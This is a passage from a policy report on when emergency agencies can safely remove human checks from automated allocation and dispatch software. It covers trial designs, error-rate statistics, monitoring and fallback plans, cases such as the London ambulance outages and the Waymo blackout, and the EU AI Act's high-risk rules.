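The researchers then ran the software silently at 12 London sites in 2023, on 9,266 cases. Using thresholds set from older data, it would have called back 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other for further tests. The first human readers called back 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the thresholds, and the software's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent, still above the readers' rates. The software ranked the cases as well as it had in the replay, but the mix of cases had shifted since 2016, so the old thresholds no longer fitted.

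Emergency agencies change their forms, radios and stock systems too, so they should expect similar shifts. Shadow running, in which the software processes recent requests but nobody acts on its answers, lets agencies reset a cutoff before it affects anyone. But a run during a quiet spring provides little evidence about how the software would perform in a hurricane, and no shadow run shows what happens when people act on the software's answers.

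Supervised use begins to show this, because the software's proposals now lead to real deliveries. But an agency can't judge the software only by how often reviewers reject its proposals, because reviewers may miss mistakes. If they reject 1 percent of proposals, all correctly, the software's error rate could be 1 percent if they catch every mistake, or 4 percent if they catch a quarter of them.

The agency can estimate how many errors reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose it adds 40 deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and blocks them at a later step so that no truck is sent out because of them. If reviewers catch 20, they are catching about half of the errors, and the software's true error rate is about 2 percent, double the rate that reviewers find. This is a rough estimate, because with only 40 planted cases the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent.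 It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Planting errors takes up reviewers' time, so the agency should stop doing it during a surge.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the check

The most direct test is to remove the check from some requests, chosen at random, and compare their outcomes with those of requests that are still checked. The Copenhagen trial randomized alerts but kept the dispatcher in every case, so it tested the effect of advice, not of removing the dispatcher. People can reasonably object to skipping review at random where a mistake could kill someone, which is a reason to begin with requests like bottled water. Where nobody knows whether review helps, a county whose request skips it may be no worse off, and may get its water sooner.

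A non-inferiority trial requires evidence that removing a check doesn't make outcomes worse by more than an accepted margin. The agency sets the margin beforehand, and removal passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of it. Suppose the margin is one extra wrong release per 100 requests. Removal passes if the interval runs from 0.4 fewer to 0.7 more, but fails if it runs from 2 fewer to 2 more, even though the best estimate is then no difference. It is a common mistake to conclude that removal is safe because a small trial found no statistically significant difference, since the trial may have had too few cases to detect one.

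In the earlier worked example, each review caused a loss of about 1.4 units through delay, labor and wrongly blocked requests, and each wrong release caused a loss of 100. On those figures, removing the check is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than about 1.4 wrong releases per 100 requests, so a wider margin could not be justified. Choosing the margin also involves a judgment about who bears the harm, and the people who depend on the requests should have a say in it before anyone sees the results.

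Narrow margins take a lot of data. If about 1 percent of releases are wrong with or without the check, and the margin is half a percentage point, a trial needs roughly 6,200 requests in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing. With a margin of a tenth of a point, it needs about 155,000. (Both figures assume that requests are independent and allow a 2.5 percent risk of passing a removal that is worse by the full margin.)

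The effects of removing checks can add up even when each removal is tested separately, so the agency should compare each new arrangement with the original chain as well as with the version it replaces.

### Changing over one district at a time

Randomizing individual requests works badly when they draw on the same stock. If unreviewed requests go through faster, they may take the last generators, and the reviewed requests will then do worse because of the trial itself. The agency can avoid much of this by randomizing whole districts that have their own supplies.

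A stepped introduction, which researchers call a stepped-wedge design, does this while eventually removing the check in every district. Suppose a state has twelve districts. Three of them, chosen at random, drop the check in March, three more in May, and so on until September. Each district can be compared with its own past, and the districts still waiting show what would probably have happened anyway. Say wrong releases in the first three districts rise from 0.9 to 1.2 per 100 requests after March. If they also rise from 0.9 to 1.1 in the other nine, removing the check probably accounts for about 0.1 of the increase, and something else, perhaps a bad storm season, for the rest.

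Because the design covers only twelve districts, a tornado in one of the first three could outweigh everything else in the results. Later months also include more districts without the check, so the analysis has to separate the effect of removing it from any trend over the year. Drawing the order by lot helps because officials would otherwise tend to start with the best-run districts, which might have done well with or without the check.

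### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial, now completed, removed one human reader from most breast screening cases. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44 percent. If every mammogram was read either once or twice, close to nine in ten women had only one reader.

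Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. They chose a margin of 20 percent, so the rate with software could be at most 1.2 times the rate with two readers.

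| Result | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly passed | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new arrangement passed because the top of the interval was below the limit of 1.2. The trial did not show that the arrangement reduced interval cancers, since the interval includes 1. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives the absolute difference as a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. Although the trial had more than 105,000 participants, this comparison was based on only 175 interval cancers.

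Parts of the trial's design would work well for emergency requests. The researchers judged the readers by cancers that appeared later, not by whether the software agreed with a radiologist. Similarly, a state allocating generators would find out what happened at every nursing home that requested one, including those it refused. The trial also kept a second reader for the riskiest cases, much as operating limits send exceptions to a person. The researchers also looked for harm early. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with software and 5.1 without, which was enough to suggest that detection had not fallen.

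The trial is weaker evidence for removing the last person in a chain, because a radiologist still read every mammogram with the software's marks to help. An agency that removed one reviewer and gave the other no such help could not rely on this result. The ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closer to testing software alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that the software by itself detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04). Radiologists and software read the same mammograms in that trial, so it compared what each would have found. It did not test what happens to women whose mammograms no radiologist has checked.

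A trial is also harder to run in emergencies than in screening. One woman's mammogram doesn't prevent another woman from having one, but a generator sent to one site is unavailable to others. Screening services can plan their workload months ahead. MASAI recruited from April 2021 to December 2022 and finished its follow-up by December 2025. An agency could learn within days whether a generator arrived, but it might wait years for enough hurricanes to complete a trial.

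### Testing every affected group

A good overall result can hide harm to a small group. Suppose people assign the wrong priority to 2 percent of emergency calls. With software, the rate falls to 1.6 percent for most callers but rises to 6 percent for the 5 percent of callers with strong accents. The overall rate improves to 1.8 percent, but callers with strong accents now face three times their previous risk.

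The claim therefore has to hold for each group separately, which takes far more data. If a group makes up 5 percent of requests and needs 6,200 cases in each arm, the trial needs about 124,000 requests in each arm. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities in the British mammography study, but even at that study's size, the software failed the 5-point margin in two small groups. Among women from one tenth of a national deprivation index, it found 7 points more of the cancers than the first reader did, but failed because there were so few cancers that the interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it did about 5 points worse, with an interval from 16 points worse to no difference.

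If the software appears to do worse for one group, the agency should investigate. If a group has a good estimate but a wide interval, the agency mainly needs more data, which it could get by sampling more requests from that group. In both cases the claim remains unproven, so the human check should stay for now. Testing many groups will also produce some failures by chance, which is a reason to name the groups beforehand and to repeat any test that gives a surprising result before acting on it.

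The groups need not be demographic. In the British replay, the software called back 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3 percent of those imaged on an older model from the same maker. For generators, the agency might compare rural with urban counties, or requests made by phone with those made by form.

### Limited release and rare errors

A trial can compare common errors, but a catastrophic error may be too rare to appear in it. A limited release lets an agency observe more decisions while keeping the possible damage small. For example, software might send out up to 100 cases of water at a time in one county before the state raises the limit or adds another county. The agency should write down beforehand how many decisions it wants to observe at each step and what result would end the release.

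Suppose the software makes no serious error in n requests. If its true rate of serious error is π, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − π)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

If a check finds no errors in n requests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 requests without an error, the rate could still be about 3 percent, and an agency needs about 3,000 such requests to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this simple rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the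 exact version.

Software that only just meets the standard will probably fail the test. With a true rate of 1 in 3,000, it has only a 37 percent chance of handling 3,000 requests without a serious error, and at 1 in 10,000 the chance is 74 percent. If one error occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the agency needs around 4,700 cases to make the same claim. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug side effects. If 150 of the 3,000 requests came through an interpreter and none had a serious error, the upper limit for those requests is 2 percent.

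The limit is the worst rate consistent with the record, and the true rate may be much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Adding the limits for five automated steps would therefore overstate the plausible risk of the whole chain, so testing the chain as a unit is better.

Capping the damage from any single mistake reduces the evidence required. If operating limits cap the harm from the worst wrong release at 5 units instead of 100, the agency can tolerate an error rate twenty times as high for the same expected loss. The maximum acceptable error rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, and 150 error-free requests are enough evidence instead of 3,000. This is a strong reason to start with small quantities, as long as the purchasing system enforces the cap and many small mistakes can't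 add up to a large one.

### Requests from the same disaster

The rule of 3/n assumes independent cases, and requests in one disaster aren't independent. They come from the same counties in the same weather, and a faulty list of shelters can spoil hundreds of them at once. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two requests from one disaster are no more alike than two from different disasters, and 1 if every request in a disaster has the same result. The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance reduces the useful sample:

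Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

When disasters differ in size, m is the average size weighted by the number of requests, which is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total number of requests. Bateman's 2,151 requests came from nine disasters, ranging from 3 requests for a storm to 1,251 for COVID-19, and m is about 880. Assuming ρ is 0.05, the design effect is about 45, so the 2,151 requests provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

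| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent requests | Upper limit if no serious error occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,151 | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 220 | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 45 | 48 | 6% |
| 0.10 | 89 | 24 | 12% |

These limits show how little a sample of nine disasters without an error could prove. They don't estimate Hawaii's actual error rate. The calculation is approximate because the design effect comes from the statistics of averages, and a record with no errors gives no information about how strongly errors cluster.

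Additional requests from the same disaster soon add little evidence. However many requests it produces, one disaster is worth at most 1/ρ independent cases, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. At that value, showing that the serious error rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take at least 150 disasters. London's ambulance service received 3,000 calls in less than two days in 1992, but they would have been worth fewer than 3,000 independent cases because they shared the same weather, staff and software faults.

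A single state can't wait for 150 disasters, but it can pool results with other states that use the same software, if they agree on what counts as a serious error. It can also gather evidence across many ordinary days, though that won't show how the software behaves in a hurricane. For some high-stakes classes, it may take decades to get enough evidence, and a person should continue to check them.

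### Exercises and simulation for unseen conditions

An agency can simulate conditions that its records don't contain, but averaging the results over many simulated disasters can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose plan A causes 10 units of harm in an ordinary storm and 90 if the phone network fails, while plan B causes 14 in an ordinary storm and 30 if the network fails. If the network fails in one storm out of 20, plan A has the lower average harm, 14.0 compared with 14.8, but it causes three times as much harm as plan B when the phones are down.

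Dai and colleagues recommend looking for the worst case within a set of believable conditions. In mathematical form, the agency solves

min over θ of max over P of E[C(θ, x)]

where θ is the allocation policy, x is what happens in the disaster, C is the resulting harm, and E is its average when conditions follow P. The maximum covers every set of conditions P that planners consider credible. By this standard the agency would choose plan B. The answer depends on what they include. If they leave out a network failure, they will choose plan A, and if they include every imaginable catastrophe, the software may hold generators back for disasters that never come. Dai and colleagues suggest setting the range from past periods of stress and reporting average and worst-case results together, so that officials can see what the extra caution costs.

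Exercises also test the people. A state can ask county staff to send requests for a mock hurricane, then double the volume, cut off a few counties, and supply stock figures that are six hours out of date. In London, an exercise that combined heavy demand with wrong vehicle locations might have exposed the problem before any patient was waiting.

Neither method can establish how often software will fail, because nobody knows how often each imagined condition will occur, and people in an exercise know that no one is in danger. A failure is still a good reason to keep the check until developers have fixed the cause. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence for removing it, since the designers may not have imagined the condition that matters. In December 2025 an American regulator disclosed a Waymo recall over software that could make its driverless cars pass stopped school buses. Dai and colleagues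 cite it as an example of how even a highly engineered system can mishandle a rare and dangerous situation.

### Minimum evidence for each check

Some checks need less testing than others before they are removed. A mistake about a blank field does little harm and is easy to find, so a randomized trial would be excessive. But anything less than a randomized trial would leave the main claim unproven for software that judges the urgency of emergency calls. The table gives a judgment of the minimum evidence needed for each check, assuming the software has already passed a replay of disasters that its developers did not use to build it. Removing a check would still depend on the law and on monitoring after release.

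| Check | Minimum further evidence | When a person should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Blank fields and the sender's authority | Planted faults and several weeks of shadow running | The list of authorized senders is out of date |
| Duplicate requests | Shadow running through a surge, with calls to both requesters in a sample of proposed merges | Records match on address but differ elsewhere |
| Need and description of equipment | Shadow running, with calls or visits to a random sample of sites | Lives depend on the equipment and the site is out of contact |
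| Exhausted local resources | Spot checks of county stock and rental firms, because past forms contain only the county's claim | The county has no current inventory |
| Ranking during a shortage | A publicly agreed rule, then simulation that carries stock forward | Officials still disagree about the rule |
| Matching equipment to a request | Supervised use, with reports on whether the equipment worked | The equipment has no clear type |
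| Cost approval | Audits of a random sample, then limited release under an enforced spending cap | The purchase exceeds the cap |
| Urgency of an emergency call | A controlled comparison of patient outcomes, with separate results by language, accent and disability | Results for any group are poor or too uncertain |
| Choice of ambulance | A full-load exercise with some wrong locations, then stepped introduction across districts | Vehicle locations are unreliable |
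| Household payments and refusals | Random audits of both, then a controlled comparison that follows refused families | The software proposes a refusal and its error rate is unknown |
| Confirmation of a flood trigger | Shadow running through a flood season, with tests of late and missing readings | Instruments disagree or stop reporting |

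## Monitoring, fallback and putting people back

Evidence for removing a human check comes from a particular period, and conditions change afterwards. Counties rewrite their forms, vendors update their models, and a warehouse starts counting pallets instead of cases. The reviewer who might have noticed these changes has moved to other work. An agency therefore has to keep measuring the software's decisions while the software acts alone, and it needs people who can take the work back.

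### Random audits and what complaints miss

In a random audit, staff draw past allocations by lot, find out what each requester needed and received, and judge whether the decision was right. If 1 percent of allocations are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one wrong allocation is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95 percent. Finding one error is much easier than noticing that errors have become more common. At a 1 percent error rate, a sample of 300 contains three errors on average, and about 3 percent of samples contain seven or more. Suppose the agency audits 300 allocations a month and investigates whenever it finds at least seven errors. If the error rate doubles to 2 percent, the audit will trigger an investigation in only about 39 percent of months. With 1,200 allocations a month and an alarm at 19 errors, that rises to about 87 percent, for four times the labor.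 An agency short of auditors can examine every generator request from a nursing home and one water delivery in a hundred, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

Some dispatch centers already audit their calls. *Telephone CPR Instructions in Emergency Dispatch Systems*, a survey published in 2015, found that 46 percent of American 911 centers reviewed at least a tenth of their recorded calls, but only 7 percent reviewed the ambulance crews' records. Many centers could therefore judge how a call-taker had handled a call, but few compared that with what the crew found.

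Complaints and reversed decisions are easier to collect, and a sudden rise in either deserves attention the same day. But an agency that audits only complaints misses everyone who doesn't complain. Some people don't know that the refusal was a mistake, and others have no working phone. Suppose software wrongly refuses 10 households in one town, where half of them complain, and 40 in another, where one in 20 does. The agency gets five complaints from the first town and two from the second, so it looks for the fault in the first town, even though the second has four times as many wrong refusals. Auditing only complaints also misses wrong approvals, because people have no reason to complain about receiving a generator they shouldn't have had.

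The London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes a helpline the service opened for people who thought the outage had harmed them. Nobody called, but a systematic review of patients' care found one person who had died after a possible delay in treatment.

The number of exceptions also needs watching for both rises and falls. A rise may mean that a storm has made requests unusual or that a data feed has failed. A sudden fall can be worse, because the part of the software that flags unusual requests may have stopped working.

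### Alarms for changed inputs

Audits take days because someone has to find out what happened to each requester, but software can check its own inputs in seconds. If a warehouse stops reporting, its last stock count stays on the screen and looks as valid as a fresh one. Each input therefore needs a maximum age, after which the software stops releasing anything that depends on it.

A drift alarm compares the current mix of requests with the mix the agency tested. One common measure is the population stability index,

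Σ (a_i − e_i) · ln(a_i / e_i)

where e_i is the share of requests in category i during testing and a_i is the share now. Suppose 20 percent of requests came by phone during testing and the rest by form, and after a storm half come by phone. The index is 0.27 + 0.14, or about 0.42, and analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index can't show whether the software's decisions have become worse. A hurricane will set off the alarm almost every time, so a rule that shut down the software whenever it went off would remove the software just when requests were most numerous. A better response is to narrow the operating limits and audit more cases until staff know whether errors have increased.

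### Returning a request class to people

Demotion means moving a request class back to an earlier stage. The agency should write the rules for it before release, because everyone has a reason to leave the software running once a queue is growing. The rules below are suggestions based on the stages described earlier.

| Signal | Response | Who may order it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock count or location is too old | Requests that depend on it go to a person | The software, automatically | Seconds |
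| One serious wrong release | Pause the class | Any supervisor on duty | Minutes |
| Errors in the audit reach the alarm level | People decide while the software runs in shadow | The official in charge of the class | The same day |
| A large drift without known errors | Narrower limits and more audits | The official in charge of the class | The same day |
| Several classes fail together, or the system freezes | Full return to manual work | The shift commander | Minutes |

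Demoting a class should be easier than restoring it. If a supervisor demotes water deliveries by mistake, reviewers do some hours of unnecessary work, but if the supervisor has to wait for permission, one error may repeat across every shelter. Staff should restore the class only after they have found the cause, tested the repair and obtained the accountable official's approval. If the software's recommendations are suspect, returning the class to stage 2, where they are only logged, is safer than returning it to stage 3, where reviewers would see the same bad advice.

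After stopping new releases, staff still have to deal with allocations already under way. They can hold anything that hasn't left the warehouse and check it, starting with the most urgent. Trucks on the road should usually continue. If 3 of 100 loads are wrong, recalling all 100 trucks delays 97 correct deliveries, so reviewers should check the list and turn back only the trucks with wrong loads. An ambulance should keep going until another crew has accepted the call. Agencies can rarely recover cash, and they should examine each payment before asking a family to return it.

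Pausing automation for one class also adds much less manual work than a full return to manual operation. If shelter headcounts are wrong, people can take over water requests while the software continues to match generators. In a full return, people must also record requests, look for duplicates and track vehicles by hand. A full return is justified when the fault is in something every class uses, such as the stock database, or when nobody can tell which classes the fault affects.

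### When every case becomes an exception

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 30 percent of the city and darkened its traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

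SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. At least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how such companies use remote help.

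The company eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves so that they wouldn't add to the traffic. It had set its confirmation rules early in the service, and it is now giving the cars information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively. Waymo is therefore referring fewer cases to people. This is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well, but it doesn't help with the next unfamiliar situation. At a hearing in March, the company declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car, so outsiders can't judge whether it had enough operators in reserve.

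An emergency agency can make the same mistake if it sizes its reserve for ordinary days. In an earlier example, two reviewers could handle the exceptions from 200 requests an hour, and a storm raised the number of reviewers needed to seven. That assumed each reviewer still completed 12 cases an hour. Storm cases are harder, so suppose each completes only 8.

| | Ordinary hour | Storm | Storm, software withdrawn |
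|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Share that needs a person | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Cases for people | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| Cases per reviewer per hour | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Reviewers needed to keep pace | 2 | 10 | 50 |

With only two reviewers, the backlog grows by 64 cases an hour and reaches 384 after six hours. Once the storm is over, they can clear only four more cases an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes another four days to clear. Ten reviewers would have no spare capacity, and if a fifth of the staff can't get to work, the agency has to roster at least 13 to have ten available.

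Few agencies can pay 13 people to be on standby for a hurricane. They can instead train staff from other departments or, if the network works, have reviewers in a distant state log in. They also have to decide what happens to a referred request that nobody answers. Waymo's cars waited, which is dangerous when a car is blocking a fire engine. The default for a water request might be a small fixed delivery. There may be no safe default for a request for the last generator, so reviewers should see it first.

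### Losing the software when demand is highest

Jensen and colleagues found that about 78 percent of the AI products they identified for emergency management stop working if the internet connection drops. Another 11 percent can tolerate short interruptions, and 10 percent work fully offline. Nearly nine in ten run on the vendor's servers, so a county can lose a product when those servers are down or overloaded, even if its own network is working.

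Storms cut connections and also produce requests, so a vendor's average uptime can badly understate the share of requests that arrive while the software is down. Suppose storms take up 1 percent of the hours in a year but bring 20 percent of the requests. If the software is down for 1 percent of ordinary hours and a third of storm hours, it is available nearly 99 percent of the time, yet it misses about 7.5 percent of requests as they arrive.

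*Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a preprint review of 198 studies, describes how damage to power and communications brought down automated response in the 2018 Indonesian earthquake. It recommends graceful degradation, in which a system loses functions gradually instead of all at once, with clear routes for passing control to people. For generators, the fallback might be a laptop that holds a recent copy of the stock list and applies a simple ranking rule offline. If the laptop fails, staff would need a printed list of nursing homes and clinics, with their voltages and radio contacts.

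### London's outage on New Year's Day 2017

The London Ambulance Service already had a paper fallback and had trained its control-room staff to use it, so it was better prepared than in November 1992, when nobody appeared to have tested the backup server. It also had plenty of warning that it would need the fallback, because its dispatch system had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, some lasting more than four hours.

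A software upgrade 18 months earlier caused the 2017 failure by preventing the system from properly emptying a database feature called the Recycle Bin. Under the heavy load of New Year's night, the process that managed the bin took up all the system's resources. By half past midnight, the software was too slow for staff to use it to take calls or send ambulances.

Staff at London's ambulance service switched to paper for about six hours. They used a card index with the same triage system as the software, but it took much longer. The service normally gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., and on New Year's Day it regularly gets more than 2,500. Staff concentrated on the sickest patients and sent some low-risk callers to the NHS's non-emergency line, but they still couldn't keep up. The service declared a major incident and asked neighboring ambulance services for help, but they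 had their own New Year's calls and could do little. It then had calls redirected automatically to other emergency services, which answered and assessed 494 of them.

The software was available again within 90 minutes, but returning to full normal operations took another four hours, during which staff had to reconcile the paper records with it while new calls kept coming in. An agency that planned only for the time its system was down would have underestimated the length of this disruption by more than two-thirds.

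The emergency call for the patient who died came at the height of demand. Staff gave it the second-highest priority and stayed on the line because no ambulance was free. When the patient suddenly got worse, they raised the priority, and an ambulance arrived in 12 minutes, too late. The reviews concluded that the volume of calls and the manual system may have delayed treatment, and left it to the coroner to determine the effect of any delay. They found no other significant effect on patients, and credited the extra clinicians on duty with helping to spot patients who were getting worse.

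Many of the 55 recommendations are useful for any agency with a paper fallback:

- Give control-room staff and ambulance crews regular refresher training, since each depends on information from the other.
- Provide cards listing the fields staff must fill in, and have supervisors check the forms during the outage.
- Put the paper form's number in the call log, so that staff don't link the wrong records afterwards.
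- Monitor all the system's resources, and work through a full checklist before returning it to service.
- Switch the system off on purpose as part of preparing for busy events such as New Year's Eve.

The service had run three planned outages in 2014 and two in 2015, and the review lists none for 2016. It held another in February 2017. On April 26 it moved to paper overnight for maintenance. The update failed, so the service restored the previous version and stayed on paper until 1:30 the next afternoon. This time there were no measurable delays and no diverted calls. The lower number of calls helped, and recent practice may have too, but their effects can't be separated, so a successful drill on a quiet night is weak evidence that paper will work when there are many calls.

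### Whether people can still do the work

A fallback also depends on people who remember how to decide. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles and found that people lose substantial skill without practice, an average of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. The loss was greater for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, and for tasks that demand accuracy than for those that demand speed. People who review requests are therefore likely to be vulnerable to it. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of skills that involve movement, notes that most studies in earlier reviews covered only short gaps in practice.

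In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether working with AI has a similar effect. They randomly gave some online volunteers an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then took it away. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 77 percent. Most of the decline was among people who said they had asked for answers outright; they solved 65 percent. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the people without AI, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so that comparison may reflect differences between them. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nothing was at stake, so the result may reflect reduced effort more than lost skill.

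Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their scores with help overestimated how well they would do alone. An agency therefore can't judge its reviewers' readiness from their work with the software running.

The evidence from professionals is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI that points out growths, and in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without the AI in the three months afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

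*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used similar software, and found no loss of skill. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before using the software and 27.2 percent after. But the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate decline. The doctors in both countries also kept performing colonoscopies, whereas a reviewer whose check has been removed stops reviewing altogether. The reviewer's situation is closer to the one in the older studies of skills that people don't use.

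### What drills and manual days achieve

The best evidence on drills comes from resuscitation. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, found that people kept their skills better after spaced sessions than after a single one, although many of the studies were short and several had a moderate or high risk of bias. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in defibrillation and emergency airway care declines within four to six months of training. Annual drills would therefore leave a long gap between this decline and the next practice.

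Refreshers don't preserve every part of a skill equally. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, trainees' average practical score fell from 16.3 at the first refresher to 14.8 by the start of the second, but they started ventilation sooner, after about 70 seconds instead of 84. Direct evidence about experienced staff is limited, even in medicine. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found few studies designed mainly to measure skill loss and little data on practicing senior doctors.

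A drill also tests only the conditions its designers include. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes an exercise in which a Korean hospital loses its records and ordering systems but keeps its network and internal messaging. That is a reasonable model of a hacked hospital, but an agency preparing for a hurricane should also switch off the network and send in requests at the rate it expects in a storm.

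Evidence for rotating staff through manual work, or for setting aside manual days, is thinner still. London's experience in 2017 is encouraging but has no comparison group. An agency could try this with little staff time by giving reviewers a random 5 percent of ordinary requests while the software runs in shadow. With 1,000 requests a week and ten reviewers, each would decide five a week. The agency could also keep comparing its reviewers with its software, which it otherwise can't do once the human check is removed. Five routine cases a week won't prepare anyone for an emergency like a flooded hospital, so reviewers would still need drills for rare and difficult cases.

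## Where the law requires a person

An agency may be unable to remove a check because the law requires a person there, even if it has good evidence for removing the check and a fallback that works. Managers often describe such rules as requiring "a human in the loop", a phrase that covers four different legal demands. These demands allow very different amounts of automation.

| Legal demand | Example | What software may still do | Check it mainly protects |
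|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the decision | For a state, only the governor can ask the President to declare a major disaster | Prepare and recommend, up to stage 3 | The request for exceptional help |
| A person can intervene | The human-oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act | Act alone, if someone can override or stop it | Urgency of calls, choice of ambulance |
| A person reviews the decision on request | Appeals against FEMA's decisions on aid | Make the first decision | Household payments and refusals |
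| A named official authorizes spending | Agreements between states that lend each other crews | Everything except commit the money | Cost approval |

If an agency treats a right of appeal as a duty to approve every payment by hand, it delays payments for a check the law doesn't require. An agency may also not get its money back if it relies on a stop button where the law requires an official's signature.

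Whether a required signature can be removed also depends on who made the rule. Secretary Noem's $100,000 approval rule was a departmental memo, and her successor could cancel it himself. Only Congress can change who asks for a disaster declaration. An agency should trace each signature to a statute, a regulation, an agreement or a memo before concluding that it has to stay.

### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

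The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for the "high-risk" systems listed in its Annex III. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls from individuals, and systems that dispatch police, fire or medical crews or set the priority of dispatches. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (Springlex, 2024). A charity that pays flood victims with its own money falls outside point 5(a) unless it acts for a public authority.

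The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that high-risk systems are legal and that human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, the Commission published the draft on May 19 and took comments until July 23, so the final version may differ.

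The Act exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of systems that are exempt and systems that aren't.

| System | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies emergency calls and routes crews | High-risk | It sets priority and dispatches |
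| Alerts a call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps classify the call, although the call-taker decides |
| Transcribes an unclear call and picks out keywords | Not covered | It doesn't evaluate the call |
| Recommends where to send crews in a wildfire | High-risk | It shapes the dispatch of crews |
| Interprets fire-risk data before a commander decides | Exempt | It does preparatory work |
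| Flags benefit claims for possible fraud | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a payment |
| Translates an application for aid | Exempt | Translation doesn't decide the claim |
| Assesses a company's claim for repayment of costs | Not covered | The claimant isn't an individual |

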